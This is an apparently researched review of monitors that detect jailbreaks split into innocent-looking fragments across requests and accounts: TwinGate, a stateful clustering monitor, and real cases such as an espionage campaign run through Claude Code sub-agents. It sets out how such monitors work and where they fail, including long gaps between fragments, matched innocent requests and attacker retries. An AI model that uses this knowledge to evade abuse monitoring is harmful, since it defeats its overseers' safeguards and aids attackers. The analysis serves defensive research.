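Call the requests *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃ and so on, in order of arrival. When request *q*ₜ arrives, the monitor knows its text and the history *H*ₜ₋₁, which contains the earlier requests but nothing about who sent them. From these it has to compute a decision:

*F*(*q*ₜ, *H*ₜ₋₁) = 1 (allow) or 0 (block)

The monitor has to judge each request before the model answers it, without seeing any later requests. The fragments *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ of one malicious aim are scattered through the stream, with any number of strangers' requests between them. For a phishing kit, the login page might be request 1,000, the email request 250,000 and the link request 900,000. When the first fragment arrives, the history contains no other fragment to link it to, so the developers accept that it will get through. The monitor has to recognize one of the later fragments.

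The history would soon be too long for a language model to reread for every request, so TwinGate stores embeddings of past requests and searches for the one closest to the new request.

### An encoder trained to group fragments by aim

TwinGate has two encoders, models that turn a text into an embedding. The first is an existing encoder that the developers left unchanged ("frozen"). It places texts with similar meanings close together, so it detects when two people ask for the same thing in slightly different words.

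That isn't enough to link fragments. A request for a login page is much more similar to innocent web designers' requests than to a request for a staff email. The developers therefore trained a second encoder, based on the language model DeBERTaV3, to place fragments that serve the same malicious aim close together even when their subjects differ.

The training method is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns from examples of what belongs together and what doesn't. The developers gave all fragments of one malicious aim the same label, regardless of which model had split the task. The encoder then processed the requests in batches, and for each malicious request *i* in a batch, the training program computed a loss, a number that is high when the embeddings are badly arranged:

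*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) · Σₚ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/τ) ]

- *z*ᵢ is the embedding of request *i*, scaled to length 1.
- *P*(*i*) is the set of other requests in the batch with the same malicious aim, and |*P*(*i*)| is their number. The first sum runs over each member *p* of this set.
- *j* runs over every other request in the batch, whether malicious or innocent.
- *z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ is the dot product of two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, it measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1.
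- τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity.

The fraction in square brackets is large when request *i* is much closer to its partner than to everything else. Suppose a batch contains a login-page fragment, an email fragment from the same phishing kit and two innocent requests, and τ is 0.1. If the login page has a similarity of 0.8 to the email and of 0.6 and 0.2 to the innocent requests, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If its similarity to the first innocent request were also 0.8, the fraction would fall to 0.50 and the loss would rise to 0.69. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the loss, which pulls the two fragments together and pushes the innocent requests away.

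The total loss is the average of *L*ᵢ over the malicious requests only, which is why the developers call the method asymmetric. Innocent requests appear in the denominator, as examples to keep malicious requests away from, but have no partners. With an ordinary symmetric loss, all innocent requests would form one group, and the encoder would be trained to place recipes, homework and programming questions in the same small region. According to the developers, this would also pull them dangerously close to the malicious requests.

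The developers also included the original, unsplit request in the training data as an anchor, with the same label as its fragments. A login page and a staff email have no obvious connection to each other, but each has one to phishing, so the encoder can learn to place both near the complete request, which limits how far apart they can be. For example, if each fragment is at an angle of 20° to the anchor, the fragments are at most 40° apart. A 40° angle is still quite a large gap, corresponding to a similarity of only 0.77.

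### How TwinGate decides

For each new request, TwinGate computes both embeddings and then goes through two stages:

1. It searches the frozen encoder's embeddings for the most similar earlier request. If the similarity exceeds a threshold τ_sem, TwinGate treats the new request as a repeat, copies the earlier decision and stops.
2. Otherwise, it searches the trained encoder's embeddings. If the highest similarity exceeds a second threshold, τ_int, it blocks the request. If not, it allows it.

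In both cases, TwinGate then adds the embeddings and the decision to its history.

The table shows how three requests move through these stages. The scores are invented, and the thresholds are 0.95 for the first stage and 0.85 for the second.

| Request | Best match, frozen encoder | Best match, trained encoder | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An attacker asks for a login page | 0.62 | 0.41 | Allow |
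| 2. A web designer asks for almost the same page | 0.97 (request 1) | Not used | Allow, copied from request 1 |
| 3. The attacker asks for a staff email | 0.55 | 0.91 (request 1) | Block |

The first request resembles nothing in the history. The second is so similar to the first that TwinGate copies the decision it made for the first. Without this stage, the web designer's request would probably count as a second fragment of the attack, because the trained encoder also places nearly identical requests close together. The third request looks new to the frozen encoder, but the trained encoder places it near the login page request, so TwinGate blocks it.

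TwinGate doesn't consider who sent a request, so it would make the same decision if the third request came from an office worker who had never asked for a login page.

### Results on 3.62 million requests

The developers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests. It includes fragments of more than 8,600 malicious aims, which several language models had split, along with 250,000 harmless aims and 603,000 unsplit requests. They used separate validation data to choose the thresholds and left the complete malicious requests out of the test, since an attacker who splits a task never sends the original.

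TwinGate had a recall above 0.76 with a false positive rate below 0.2% of requests. Blocking requests at random at that rate would catch only about 1% of six-fragment campaigns, so the trained encoder did far better than chance. At the same false positive rate, two stateless filters, including Llama Guard 3, caught far fewer campaigns. A monitor that reread a fixed number of recent requests had competitive recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of innocent requests.

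The developers also tried requiring two or three close matches before blocking, in a test where each malicious aim appeared in only one split version. The false positive rate stayed below 0.2% throughout.

| Close matches required | Recall | Average position of first blocked fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 4.11 |

When one match was enough to trigger a block, the attacker received an average of 1.65 answers before the first block. Requiring more matches let more answers through and caught fewer campaigns, which supports the developers' choice of one.

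On a server with four graphics processors (GPUs), TwinGate handled over 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for monitors based on larger language models. It checked 99% of requests in less than 0.3 seconds each, and it can run while the main model is still processing the prompt, so users should notice little delay.

To test which parts of the design mattered, the developers removed or replaced them one at a time. Performance collapsed when they used a symmetric loss. It was also much worse when they replaced the trained encoder with a larger one without contrastive training, which suggests that general similarity of meaning can't link the fragments. Removing the original requests from the training data or dropping the frozen encoder also reduced performance substantially. But performance fell only slightly on test fragments from a splitting model excluded from training, so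 TwinGate had not just learned the patterns of particular models.

### What counts as catching a campaign

TwinGate's recall counts a campaign as caught if the system blocks at least one of its fragments. This is reasonable if the attacker needs that fragment and can't get it any other way. But a campaign also counts as caught if TwinGate blocks only the last of six fragments, or an unimportant one, and the attacker receives everything else.

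Whether attackers try again also matters. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with other monitors, one monitor stopped every attack when the attacker had a single attempt at each fragment, but almost 99% of the attacks succeeded when the attacker had two.

TwinGate's developers tested it against an automated attacker that could make repeated attempts. The attack success rate was about 99% with no defence and 9% with TwinGate. It rose to at most 18% when the attackers adapted to the system, and allowing more attempts made no meaningful difference. The 9% rate is lower than might be expected from TwinGate's recall, since a monitor that misses 23% of campaigns might be expected to let about 23% succeed. The developers attribute this to the attacker's many failed attempts, which TwinGate stored and could match with later ones. An attacker who made fewer failed attempts would give TwinGate fewer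 requests to match.

These are the most encouraging results for TwinGate, because they measure whether the attacker completed the task. But they provide little information about how innocent users are affected. At 1,000 requests per second, a false positive rate of 0.2% would mean blocking two innocent requests every second, or about 173,000 a day.

The actual rate could be higher or lower, because the developers removed repeated requests from the test data. In real traffic, many people ask the same questions, and the first stage copies earlier decisions, including mistakes. If TwinGate wrongly blocked a popular request once, it would keep blocking near-identical versions for as long as it stored the first one.

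### How long TwinGate can remember

A GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory can store the embeddings of about 6 million requests. With 7 million, memory ran out and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 0.84 seconds. The developers ran this test at 1,000 requests per second. At that rate, 6 million requests arrive in 100 minutes, so if the system deleted the oldest requests to make room, it could not connect two fragments sent two hours apart.

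The developers therefore proposed compressing the history. When memory is full, TwinGate merges similar embeddings into one representative and deletes the representatives that have gone longest without a match. The developers tested this on a stream in which the fragments of each campaign were as far apart as possible. TwinGate performed almost as well with room for a quarter of the requests as with unlimited memory. Performance declined noticeably with room for only 15%, and severely at 10%.

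With fourfold compression, 6 million embeddings could represent 24 million requests, which extends the 100 minutes to 6 hours and 40 minutes. An attacker could still evade detection by waiting until the next day. Covering a full day at this rate would take about 22 million embeddings for each encoder, or eight GPUs in total. A company would need over 200 GPUs to cover the 30 days for which OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs by default.

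A large AI company could afford that, and real traffic might compress better than the test data because it contains more repetition, so memory is a less fundamental obstacle than it first appears. But a longer history makes each innocent request more likely to match something by chance. It also requires storing information derived from users' requests for longer, and TwinGate's developers mention privacy as a reason not to keep everything.

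### One match is enough for a block

TwinGate links requests but does not add them up as a bank would add up deposits. Unlike Magnet, it has no list of the components a phishing kit needs. It also never checks whether the matching requests would together make a kit, and a single close match is enough for it to act. A bank using this method would freeze a $7,500 deposit because it resembled one other deposit, without calculating a total.

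The developers chose this rule partly for speed and partly because the attacker gets another answer each time the monitor waits for another fragment. Brown and colleagues' monitor for attacks across accounts instead collects several suspicious entries before a language model reads them together.

TwinGate can also match a request to an innocent one. The developers describe the second stage as detecting whether a request belongs to an "established cluster of malicious fragments", but their formula takes the highest similarity to any request in the history, including innocent requests that TwinGate allowed. It could hardly exclude those, because the first fragment of a campaign also looked harmless and was allowed. When the second fragment arrives, the history contains no label distinguishing the first from an innocent request.

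Two innocent requests can therefore trigger a block if the trained encoder places them close enough together. The developers implicitly acknowledge this when they explain that repeated innocent requests would look malicious without the frozen encoder. But the frozen encoder only protects nearly identical requests. If two innocent people asked different questions about the same subject, their requests would go on to the second stage. The training loss doesn't directly prevent this kind of error, because it pushes innocent requests away from malicious ones but not from each other.

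The low false positive rate shows that such matches were rare in the test. They could be more or less common on a real service, depending on what its users ask about.

### What the two theorems assume

The developers also offer two theorems about how hard TwinGate is to evade. The first limits how many fragments of one aim can avoid matching each other:

*n* ≤ (2*R* / arccos τ_int)ᵈ

Here *R* is the angular radius of the region around the original aim that contains all useful fragments, and *d* is the number of dimensions in which embeddings can vary within that region. The angle arccos τ_int is the minimum separation at which two fragments avoid a match. Only a limited number of fragments can fit in the region with at least that separation between every pair.

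The limit depends almost entirely on *d*. With *R* = 0.5 radians and a threshold of 0.95, it is about 10 fragments in two dimensions but about 96,000 in ten. The tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* averaged six fragments, so the ten-dimensional limit would be no obstacle. The formula also gives too low a limit, because it ignores plates that hang over the table's edge. The usual version of this bound adds 1 to the fraction before raising it to the power *d*.

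The theorem's main assumption is that every useful fragment lies near the original aim. Training is supposed to achieve this, but the theorem can't show that it does. If the encoder mistakenly places a fragment elsewhere, the limit doesn't apply to that fragment.

The second theorem concerns the work needed to find fragments that avoid a match. If each earlier fragment rules out a share γ of the possible wordings for the next one, the expected number of attempts for fragment *i* is at least on the order of

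1 / (1 − γ)ⁱ⁻¹

The number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of fragments, and the developers conclude that splitting a task finely becomes computationally intractable. For campaigns of ordinary length, whether this holds depends on γ. The sixth fragment would take about 6 attempts if γ is 0.3 and 100,000 if γ is 0.9. The theorem also assumes that each fragment rules out the same share, that these exclusions are roughly independent, and that suitable wordings are spread evenly across the region. The formula fits an attacker who tries wordings at random, but a more directed search might need fewer attempts.

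The theorems help explain why tighter clusters should make evasion harder, but the measured success rates of 0.09 to 0.18 are much better evidence that evasion is hard in practice.

### Malicious aims or sensitive subjects

TwinGate's false positive rate covers independent innocent requests and fragments of harmless tasks. The developers give no separate figure for innocent people who ask about the same sensitive subjects as attackers, such as security researchers, chemistry students or staff who run phishing drills. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the encoder learned to recognize that two fragments serve the same malicious aim, or just that both concern computer security. That subject is probably more common among the malicious requests than among the innocent ones.

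Every training batch contained fragments of at least two malicious aims, so TwinGate's encoder could not minimize its loss by putting everything suspicious in one group. But different malicious aims usually concern different subjects, so the encoder could still do well by sorting sensitive requests by subject.

Other detectors have made this kind of mistake. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. The classifiers were trained on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts and were over 98% accurate on similar data. But they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. They also flagged most prompts in which the researchers had replaced the harmful content with something innocent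 but kept the sentence structure. These classifiers work differently from TwinGate, so the result is only a reason to check whether TwinGate has a similar problem.

The same goes for a monitor that looks for groups of accounts copying an AI model through its answers. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, found that the monitor detected a shared change of topic rather than copying. Harmless groups working through a set of maths problems set it off in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as real copying campaigns did.

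Sun and colleagues, whose team included TwinGate's first and last authors, tested TwinGate more directly in August 2026 by running its public version on malicious programming tasks. They compared the attackers' fragments with ordinary requests and with matched innocent requests, which asked for the same piece of software in a harmless context. The table shows the AUC-ROC of the trained encoder's score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

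| Comparison | As released | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| With ordinary requests | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| With matched innocent requests | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first column is not a fair test of the idea. The released version read only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of each request, while a typical fragment in this test had about 1,300. In the matched requests, more than half of those 64 tokens belonged to an introduction they all shared. The repairs removed this introduction, raised the limit to 512 tokens and fixed an unreliable search for the nearest match.

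The repaired version could distinguish the programming tasks from ordinary requests reasonably well, but it could not distinguish attackers from innocent people asking for the same thing. It also had no usable threshold. When the researchers allowed it to block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones, it blocked nothing. Nearly every programming request, malicious or innocent, had a similarity of at least 0.999 to something in the history. When the stream contains many similar requests, finding one close neighbour is no longer evidence of an attack.

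This is strong evidence that TwinGate can't simply be installed on a service for programmers. It doesn't overturn the original results, because all the tasks came from one field, the requests were unusually long, and even the repaired encoder probably processed less than half of a typical fragment. Five of the other scoring methods separated the tasks from ordinary requests much better, with an AUC-ROC of about 0.97 to 0.99, so there is room to improve the scoring.

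The other comparison leaves less room for improvement. With the shared introduction removed, all eight scoring methods performed close to chance at telling fragments from matched innocent requests, with AUC-ROCs between 0.49 and 0.54. Both groups asked for the same software, and the only important difference was what the sender would do with the answer.

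## Clustering suspicious sessions across accounts: the online stateful monitor

TwinGate blocks a request after a single close match, even if the match is with an innocent request. In May 2026, a month after TwinGate's release, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published a monitor that requires more evidence. It groups similar activity from different accounts into clusters, adds up the suspicion scores of the entries in each cluster, and has a language model review a cluster only when the total is high enough.

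They call the stateful monitor "online" because it works while requests are still arriving. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, covers a slower alternative, in which auditors search large collections of stored agent records. Checking those records one at a time also misses misuse that is visible only across several of them. A search of stored records can help a company ban accounts, but, like a bank's suspicious activity report, it usually comes too late to stop the answer that completes a task.

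The online monitor is designed to detect hacking done with AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A 2025 espionage campaign run with such agents partly motivated its development. To create an attack for it to detect, the researchers first wrote a program in which a supervising model splits a hacking task and gives each piece to a separate session without revealing the overall aim. An ordinary monitor, which reads one session at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

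Splitting mostly helped attackers whose own model was weak. On ten hard security exercises, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% when it could delegate pieces to GPT-5.2. GLM-5, a stronger open model, solved 90% alone and 90% to 100% with GPT-5.2's help. In the BSD test, too, attackers with a strong model of their own had little to gain from the monitored service.

### From single scores to a cluster total

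The monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A first model gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model computes the request's embedding.
3. The program compares this embedding with the centroid of every existing cluster, which is the average of the embeddings in it. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. Each cluster has a buffer of suspicious entries. An entry consists of a score, a session identifier and an excerpt of the conversation.
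5. The program adds up the highest scores in the buffer. If the sum reaches a threshold, or if the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the collected entries together and decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

If *s*₁ is the highest score in a cluster's buffer, *s*₂ the second highest and so on, the condition for reviewing the cluster is

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ ≥ θ

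where *k* is the number of entries that count and θ is the threshold.

The second and third steps are a form of stream clustering, which groups items as they arrive instead of regrouping everything each time. With 10,000 clusters, placing a new request takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of clusters would take about 50 million. In the researchers' tests, the computation needed to place a request and the memory used both grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

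The next table shows an example with invented numbers. The four highest scores count, the cluster threshold is 1.6, and a single request triggers a review only if it scores at least 0.8.

| Request | Score | Sum of the four highest scores | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| From account A | 0.40 | 0.40 | No |
| From account B | 0.45 | 0.85 | No |
| From account C | 0.35 | 1.20 | No |
| From account D | 0.50 | 1.70 | Yes |

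None of these scores alone would have triggered a review. If account D's request had started a new cluster, the total would have been 0.50 and the service would have answered the request. However, by the time the review begins, the service has already answered the first three requests, because the monitor waits for more evidence than TwinGate does. This delay matters most for short campaigns.

Counting only the highest scores helps keep large clusters of harmless requests from being flagged. Forty requests that score 0.05 each total 2.0, which is above the threshold, but the highest four total only 0.20.

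The sum is still a rough measure because the scores are not independent. Treating the four scores in the table as independent probabilities of harm would give an 89% chance that at least one of the requests was harmful. However, the requests are in the same cluster because they resemble each other, so if the first model misjudges one, it will probably misjudge the others for the same reason. For example, a popular security tutorial could lead people who have never met to send moderately suspicious requests that end up in one cluster. Adding their scores would make the model's mistake look like strong evidence, so the final review has to catch such cases.

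### The model that reviews a cluster

The reviewing model receives a summary of the cluster and the buffered entries, starting with the most suspicious. Under its instructions, similar offensive steps in several sessions count as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and mentioning vulnerabilities, security exercises or patching is not by itself a reason to refuse a request.

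The monitor therefore doesn't need names or lasting accounts, but it does need requests grouped by session. On the fully untraceable stream that TwinGate assumes, the reviewer could still read the requests but couldn't tell which ones came from the same session.

Agreement between sessions is also ambiguous, because it could come from one attacker with thirty accounts or from thirty students with the same assignment. The two identical worlds imagined by Sun and colleagues pose much the same problem. The reviewer has more evidence than a similarity score, because it can read the entries and judge whether the steps form an attack. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge in the reviewer's instructions that their policy is deliberately cautious and can block legitimate defensive work.

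Banks divide the work in a similar way. Software combines many weak signals, and a person reviews the few cases where the combined evidence looks suspicious. A single near-threshold deposit or a single score of 0.45 is not enough to act on, but several together justify a closer look. The bank's reviewer can also examine the customer's history and ask where the money came from, while the language model has only the excerpts.

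A language model may also be a poor reviewer. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested language models on simulated bank transfers. In a sample of 3,753 transfers, gpt-oss-120b correctly classified 85% of the criminal ones but only 13% of the legitimate ones. Conventional machine learning programs correctly classified 57% of the criminal transfers and 95% of the legitimate ones. The sample was a reduced version of the full dataset, so these rates would not apply to a bank's whole traffic, and language models are probably better at judging conversations than payment records. Still, given this result, it isn't safe to assume that the last step will remove the false alarms of the earlier ones.

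### Results in simulated traffic

The researchers mixed attacks into simulated coding traffic, with 10 or 100 innocent conversations for every attack conversation. The table gives false positive rates per conversation.

| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
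| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison. The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where both monitors caught the same share of campaigns but the stateful one refused fewer than half as many innocent conversations.

But at 4.30%, the monitor would still refuse 43,000 innocent conversations a day on a service that has a million of them. With 100 innocent conversations for every attack, there would also be 10,000 attack conversations a day. Even if the monitor flagged all of these, at most 19% of its alarms would be correct.

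The stateful monitor also flagged attacks earlier. The researchers counted how many harmful turns the attacker took before the monitor flagged one, so zero means it refused the first. With 100 times as many innocent conversations, the attacker took 37.2 harmful turns under the ordinary monitor and 25.4 under the stateful one, about 30% fewer.

That figure may be a poor guide to how soon the monitor caught a typical campaign. Its name, TTD₉₉, suggests the 99th percentile of detection times, and the researchers gave each missed campaign a detection time equal to its full length. At the settings they compared, the ordinary monitor missed almost 32% of campaigns and the stateful monitor missed 15%, so the slowest 1% would probably consist of missed campaigns.

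It also has no penalty for flagging an attacker too early, unlike the scoring by Pramod and colleagues. An early alarm may mean that the monitor reacted to the subject rather than the harm, and the false positive rate would show this only if the innocent traffic included enough conversations on the same subjects.

About 99% of traffic needed only the first score and the search for a cluster, which added negligible delay for users. The remaining requests had to wait for the reviewing model. The share of requests that need review depends on how suspicious the traffic looks, so a service for security professionals would probably need more reviews than one for web designers.

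### Two months of attempts to defeat the monitor

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. The six produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. The targets were security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but gpt-oss-120b generally could not, so a successful attack would give the attacker something new.

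The testers had far more information than real attackers would. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster assigned to each request, and they could reset the monitor's memory and start again. This made the test harder for the monitor than one in which attackers learn only whether the service answered.

The monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model (528 of 644). It also caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within a single conversation, but with so few sessions, the true detection rate for that kind of attack could be as low as about 90%.

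The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which don't split the task. The researchers had not expected this. People who try to jailbreak a model often make many attempts and reuse variations of the same idea, even after switching to a new user ID, so the monitor placed these attempts in the same cluster, where their scores accumulated. For both distributed attacks and ordinary jailbreaks, it flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Additional text in the same conversation helped at first, but made little difference beyond roughly 8,000 tokens.

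This is encouraging because switching accounts doesn't erase a failed attempt. TwinGate reports a similar effect, since its automated attacker's failures gave the system more requests to match. But the six testers averaged about 190 user IDs each, and a person's habits are likely to recur over thousands of attempts. The test is therefore good evidence that persistent attackers leave traces across accounts, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who prepares carefully and tries once.

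The testers found two general weaknesses. Parts of one attack could end up in several neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms. The final version therefore considers related clusters together and removes duplicates before selecting the most suspicious entries. Removing duplicates should also help against the copied sessions that weakened Isak and Dressman's compression detector.

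The monitor's developers conclude that, after the repairs, an attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### Why more innocent traffic makes detection harder

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage over an ordinary monitor narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. The recall figures don't show this clearly, since the stateful monitor led by 6 to 12 percentage points with 10 innocent conversations per attack conversation and by about 11 points with 100. The change is easier to see in the number of missed campaigns, which the stateful monitor reduced by between a quarter and a half at 10 to 1, but only by a quarter at 100 to 1. These comparisons use different false positive rates, so they give only a rough idea of the change.

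The stateful monitor also had to refuse a larger share of innocent conversations to keep recall high. At 10 to 1, it caught more than 80% of campaigns while refusing no more than 3.09% of innocent conversations. At 100 to 1, it had to refuse 4.30% to catch 85%. When a monitor adds up scores, additional innocent sessions give a cluster more chances to reach the threshold by accident. They shouldn't affect the error rates of an ordinary monitor, which judges each session separately.

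For example, suppose each innocent request independently has a 0.5% chance of scoring at least 0.40, and four such scores are enough for a review. The chance that a cluster reaches this threshold rises from about 0.2% after 100 innocent requests to 74% after 1,000.

The operator could raise the threshold, but the monitor would then need more evidence from each attacker. Smaller clusters would contain fewer innocent requests but would be more likely to split up an attack. The reviewing model can dismiss some accidental alarms, but this makes reviews more frequent and leaves more decisions to the least predictable part of the system.

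Khilar found a more severe decline in a monitor for groups of accounts that copy an AI model. The monitor caught every campaign when these accounts made up 20% of the total, but none when they made up 0.5%. It failed because it selected the wrong accounts to examine. The real group's score would still have exceeded the threshold. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts to start with, the monitor could find 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed that the campaign's size was known.

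The kind of innocent traffic may matter more than the amount. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed fragments of split tasks among 50,000 real chatbot queries. For each fragment, they checked whether the query with the most similar embedding came from the same task. With an embedding model they had trained for this purpose, it did 95.7% of the time. Adding the fragments of 24 other tasks lowered this to 91.0%, while adding, for each fragment, five similar queries with different aims lowered it to 77.2%.

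Harmful tasks were affected most. With both additions, the five embedding models tested ranked a matching fragment first for only 51% to 62% of harmful fragments, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. A clustering monitor would therefore probably lose little accuracy if it received a hundred times as many recipe questions, because they would form their own clusters, but it could lose a lot if it received a hundred times as many questions about network security.

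### What the simulated traffic leaves out

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used coding work as their innocent traffic, which is a harder test than general conversation but doesn't show what would happen if innocent people asked for the same things as the attackers. Sun and colleagues tested this with an adapted version of the monitor, which grouped requests by their embeddings and sent suspicious clusters to a language model. Its scores separated the requests for attack components from ordinary traffic very well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.97. But under the same limits on false blocks that the researchers set for TwinGate, it blocked nothing, and every attack succeeded.

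This monitor was much weaker than the original. Its reviewing model had only 2 billion parameters and processed at most the first 400 characters of each request, while a typical innocent request for one of these components had more than 6,000. It was also not given the agent's actions. Without the introduction that the innocent requests shared, it gave 2,529 of 2,533 requests the same score. The failure may therefore have more to do with the weak reviewing model than with clustering. A better model could distinguish an attack from innocent work if the agents' actions differed, but not if the two records were identical.

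Real traffic also changes from week to week. The thresholds Khilar set on early weeks of real chatbot traffic caused alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign, instead of the intended 1%. Ordinary users coordinate without meaning to, for instance when a homework deadline sends many students to the same problem, and this coordination doubled between two periods of the same log. A newly discovered software flaw could have a similar effect on the online monitor, because thousands of defenders might ask on the same day how it works. The operator would have to keep adjusting the thresholds.

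Attacks are also likely to be rarer than in the simulation, where about 1% of conversations belong to an attack even at 100 to 1. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This number can't be turned into a rate, because it covers only some of the accounts Anthropic banned and nobody knows how many attackers it missed. But it suggests that misuse a company can confirm is a tiny share of the traffic on a service as large as Claude.

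A company could make attacks a larger share of the monitored traffic by filtering out unrelated requests first, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues expect the monitor to work best when such filtering is possible. But a filter that keeps only security-related requests would remove the innocent requests that are easiest to tell apart from an attack. The remaining innocent requests would come mostly from security researchers, students and system administrators, whose requests are the most likely to be clustered with an attacker's.

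## How AI companies have traced split misuse in practice

Researchers tested the monitors described so far on attacks they had made or commissioned themselves. AI companies have also caught real campaigns and have reported some of the traces that exposed the culprits. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts, although outsiders can check little of what it reports.

### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

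In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them, with AI doing 80–90% of the work.

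The hackers had built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking whether a password worked or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers claimed to be doing defensive security testing. The program kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions.

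Anthropic says little about how it noticed the campaign, except that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, so the pace may have helped reveal the campaign. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts were involved, or whether it linked them through payment details, network addresses or the requests themselves. It banned accounts "as they were identified" over a ten-day investigation, which suggests that investigators started with a few accounts and found the others from there.

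The campaign also left an unusual amount of evidence inside the service, because Claude did some of the splitting and wrote files that recorded stolen credentials and the attack's progress. An investigator who opened the right session could probably read much of the plan. In a decomposed jailbreak, however, the attacker can split the task and combine the answers outside the service, as Brown and colleagues assume in their BSD test.

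Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so we don't know how long detection took. Detection came too late for the organizations the group had already broken into. In one example, Claude took only one to four hours to get from the first scan to a foothold in the target's network. Anthropic has since begun prototyping earlier detection and developing new techniques for investigating "large-scale distributed cyber operations", so it presumably found its existing tools inadequate.

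The security blog mbgsec (2025) criticized the report for including no technical indicators, such as code or network records, that would let others investigate. The criticism is fair. The report is good evidence that attackers split tasks in practice, but very little evidence about which linking methods work.

### Thousands of accounts copying one model

Anthropic has been more forthcoming about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude, saying they had used about 24,000 false accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

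To detect either model copying or a decomposed jailbreak, the company has to work out which accounts serve the same purpose, even though each request may look harmless. The harms are different, however, and someone copying a model can easily do without any particular answer.

Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns, as if a program were distributing the work among them. Investigators also compared network addresses and examined request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The metadata led them to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of that traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's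 release.

The content of the requests also helped. Anthropic describes receiving variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. If the traffic were untraceable, this repetition and the arrival times would be almost the only evidence left.

Later campaigns were larger. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The account totals sometimes cover only part of a campaign.

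| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

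Some of these accounts would have stood out individually. At Alibaba's peak, about 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of more than 800 each. But Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, and if it spread them evenly over the 5,380 accounts, each made only five or six a day, which is normal for one user. A company could find such a network only by looking at the accounts together.

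When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second and the copying continued. Some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so requests from the same account did not necessarily come from the same company. Anthropic now tries to attribute the activity to an organization before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It also found that another company, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A company that copies Claude this way may have no accounts of its own for Anthropic to find.

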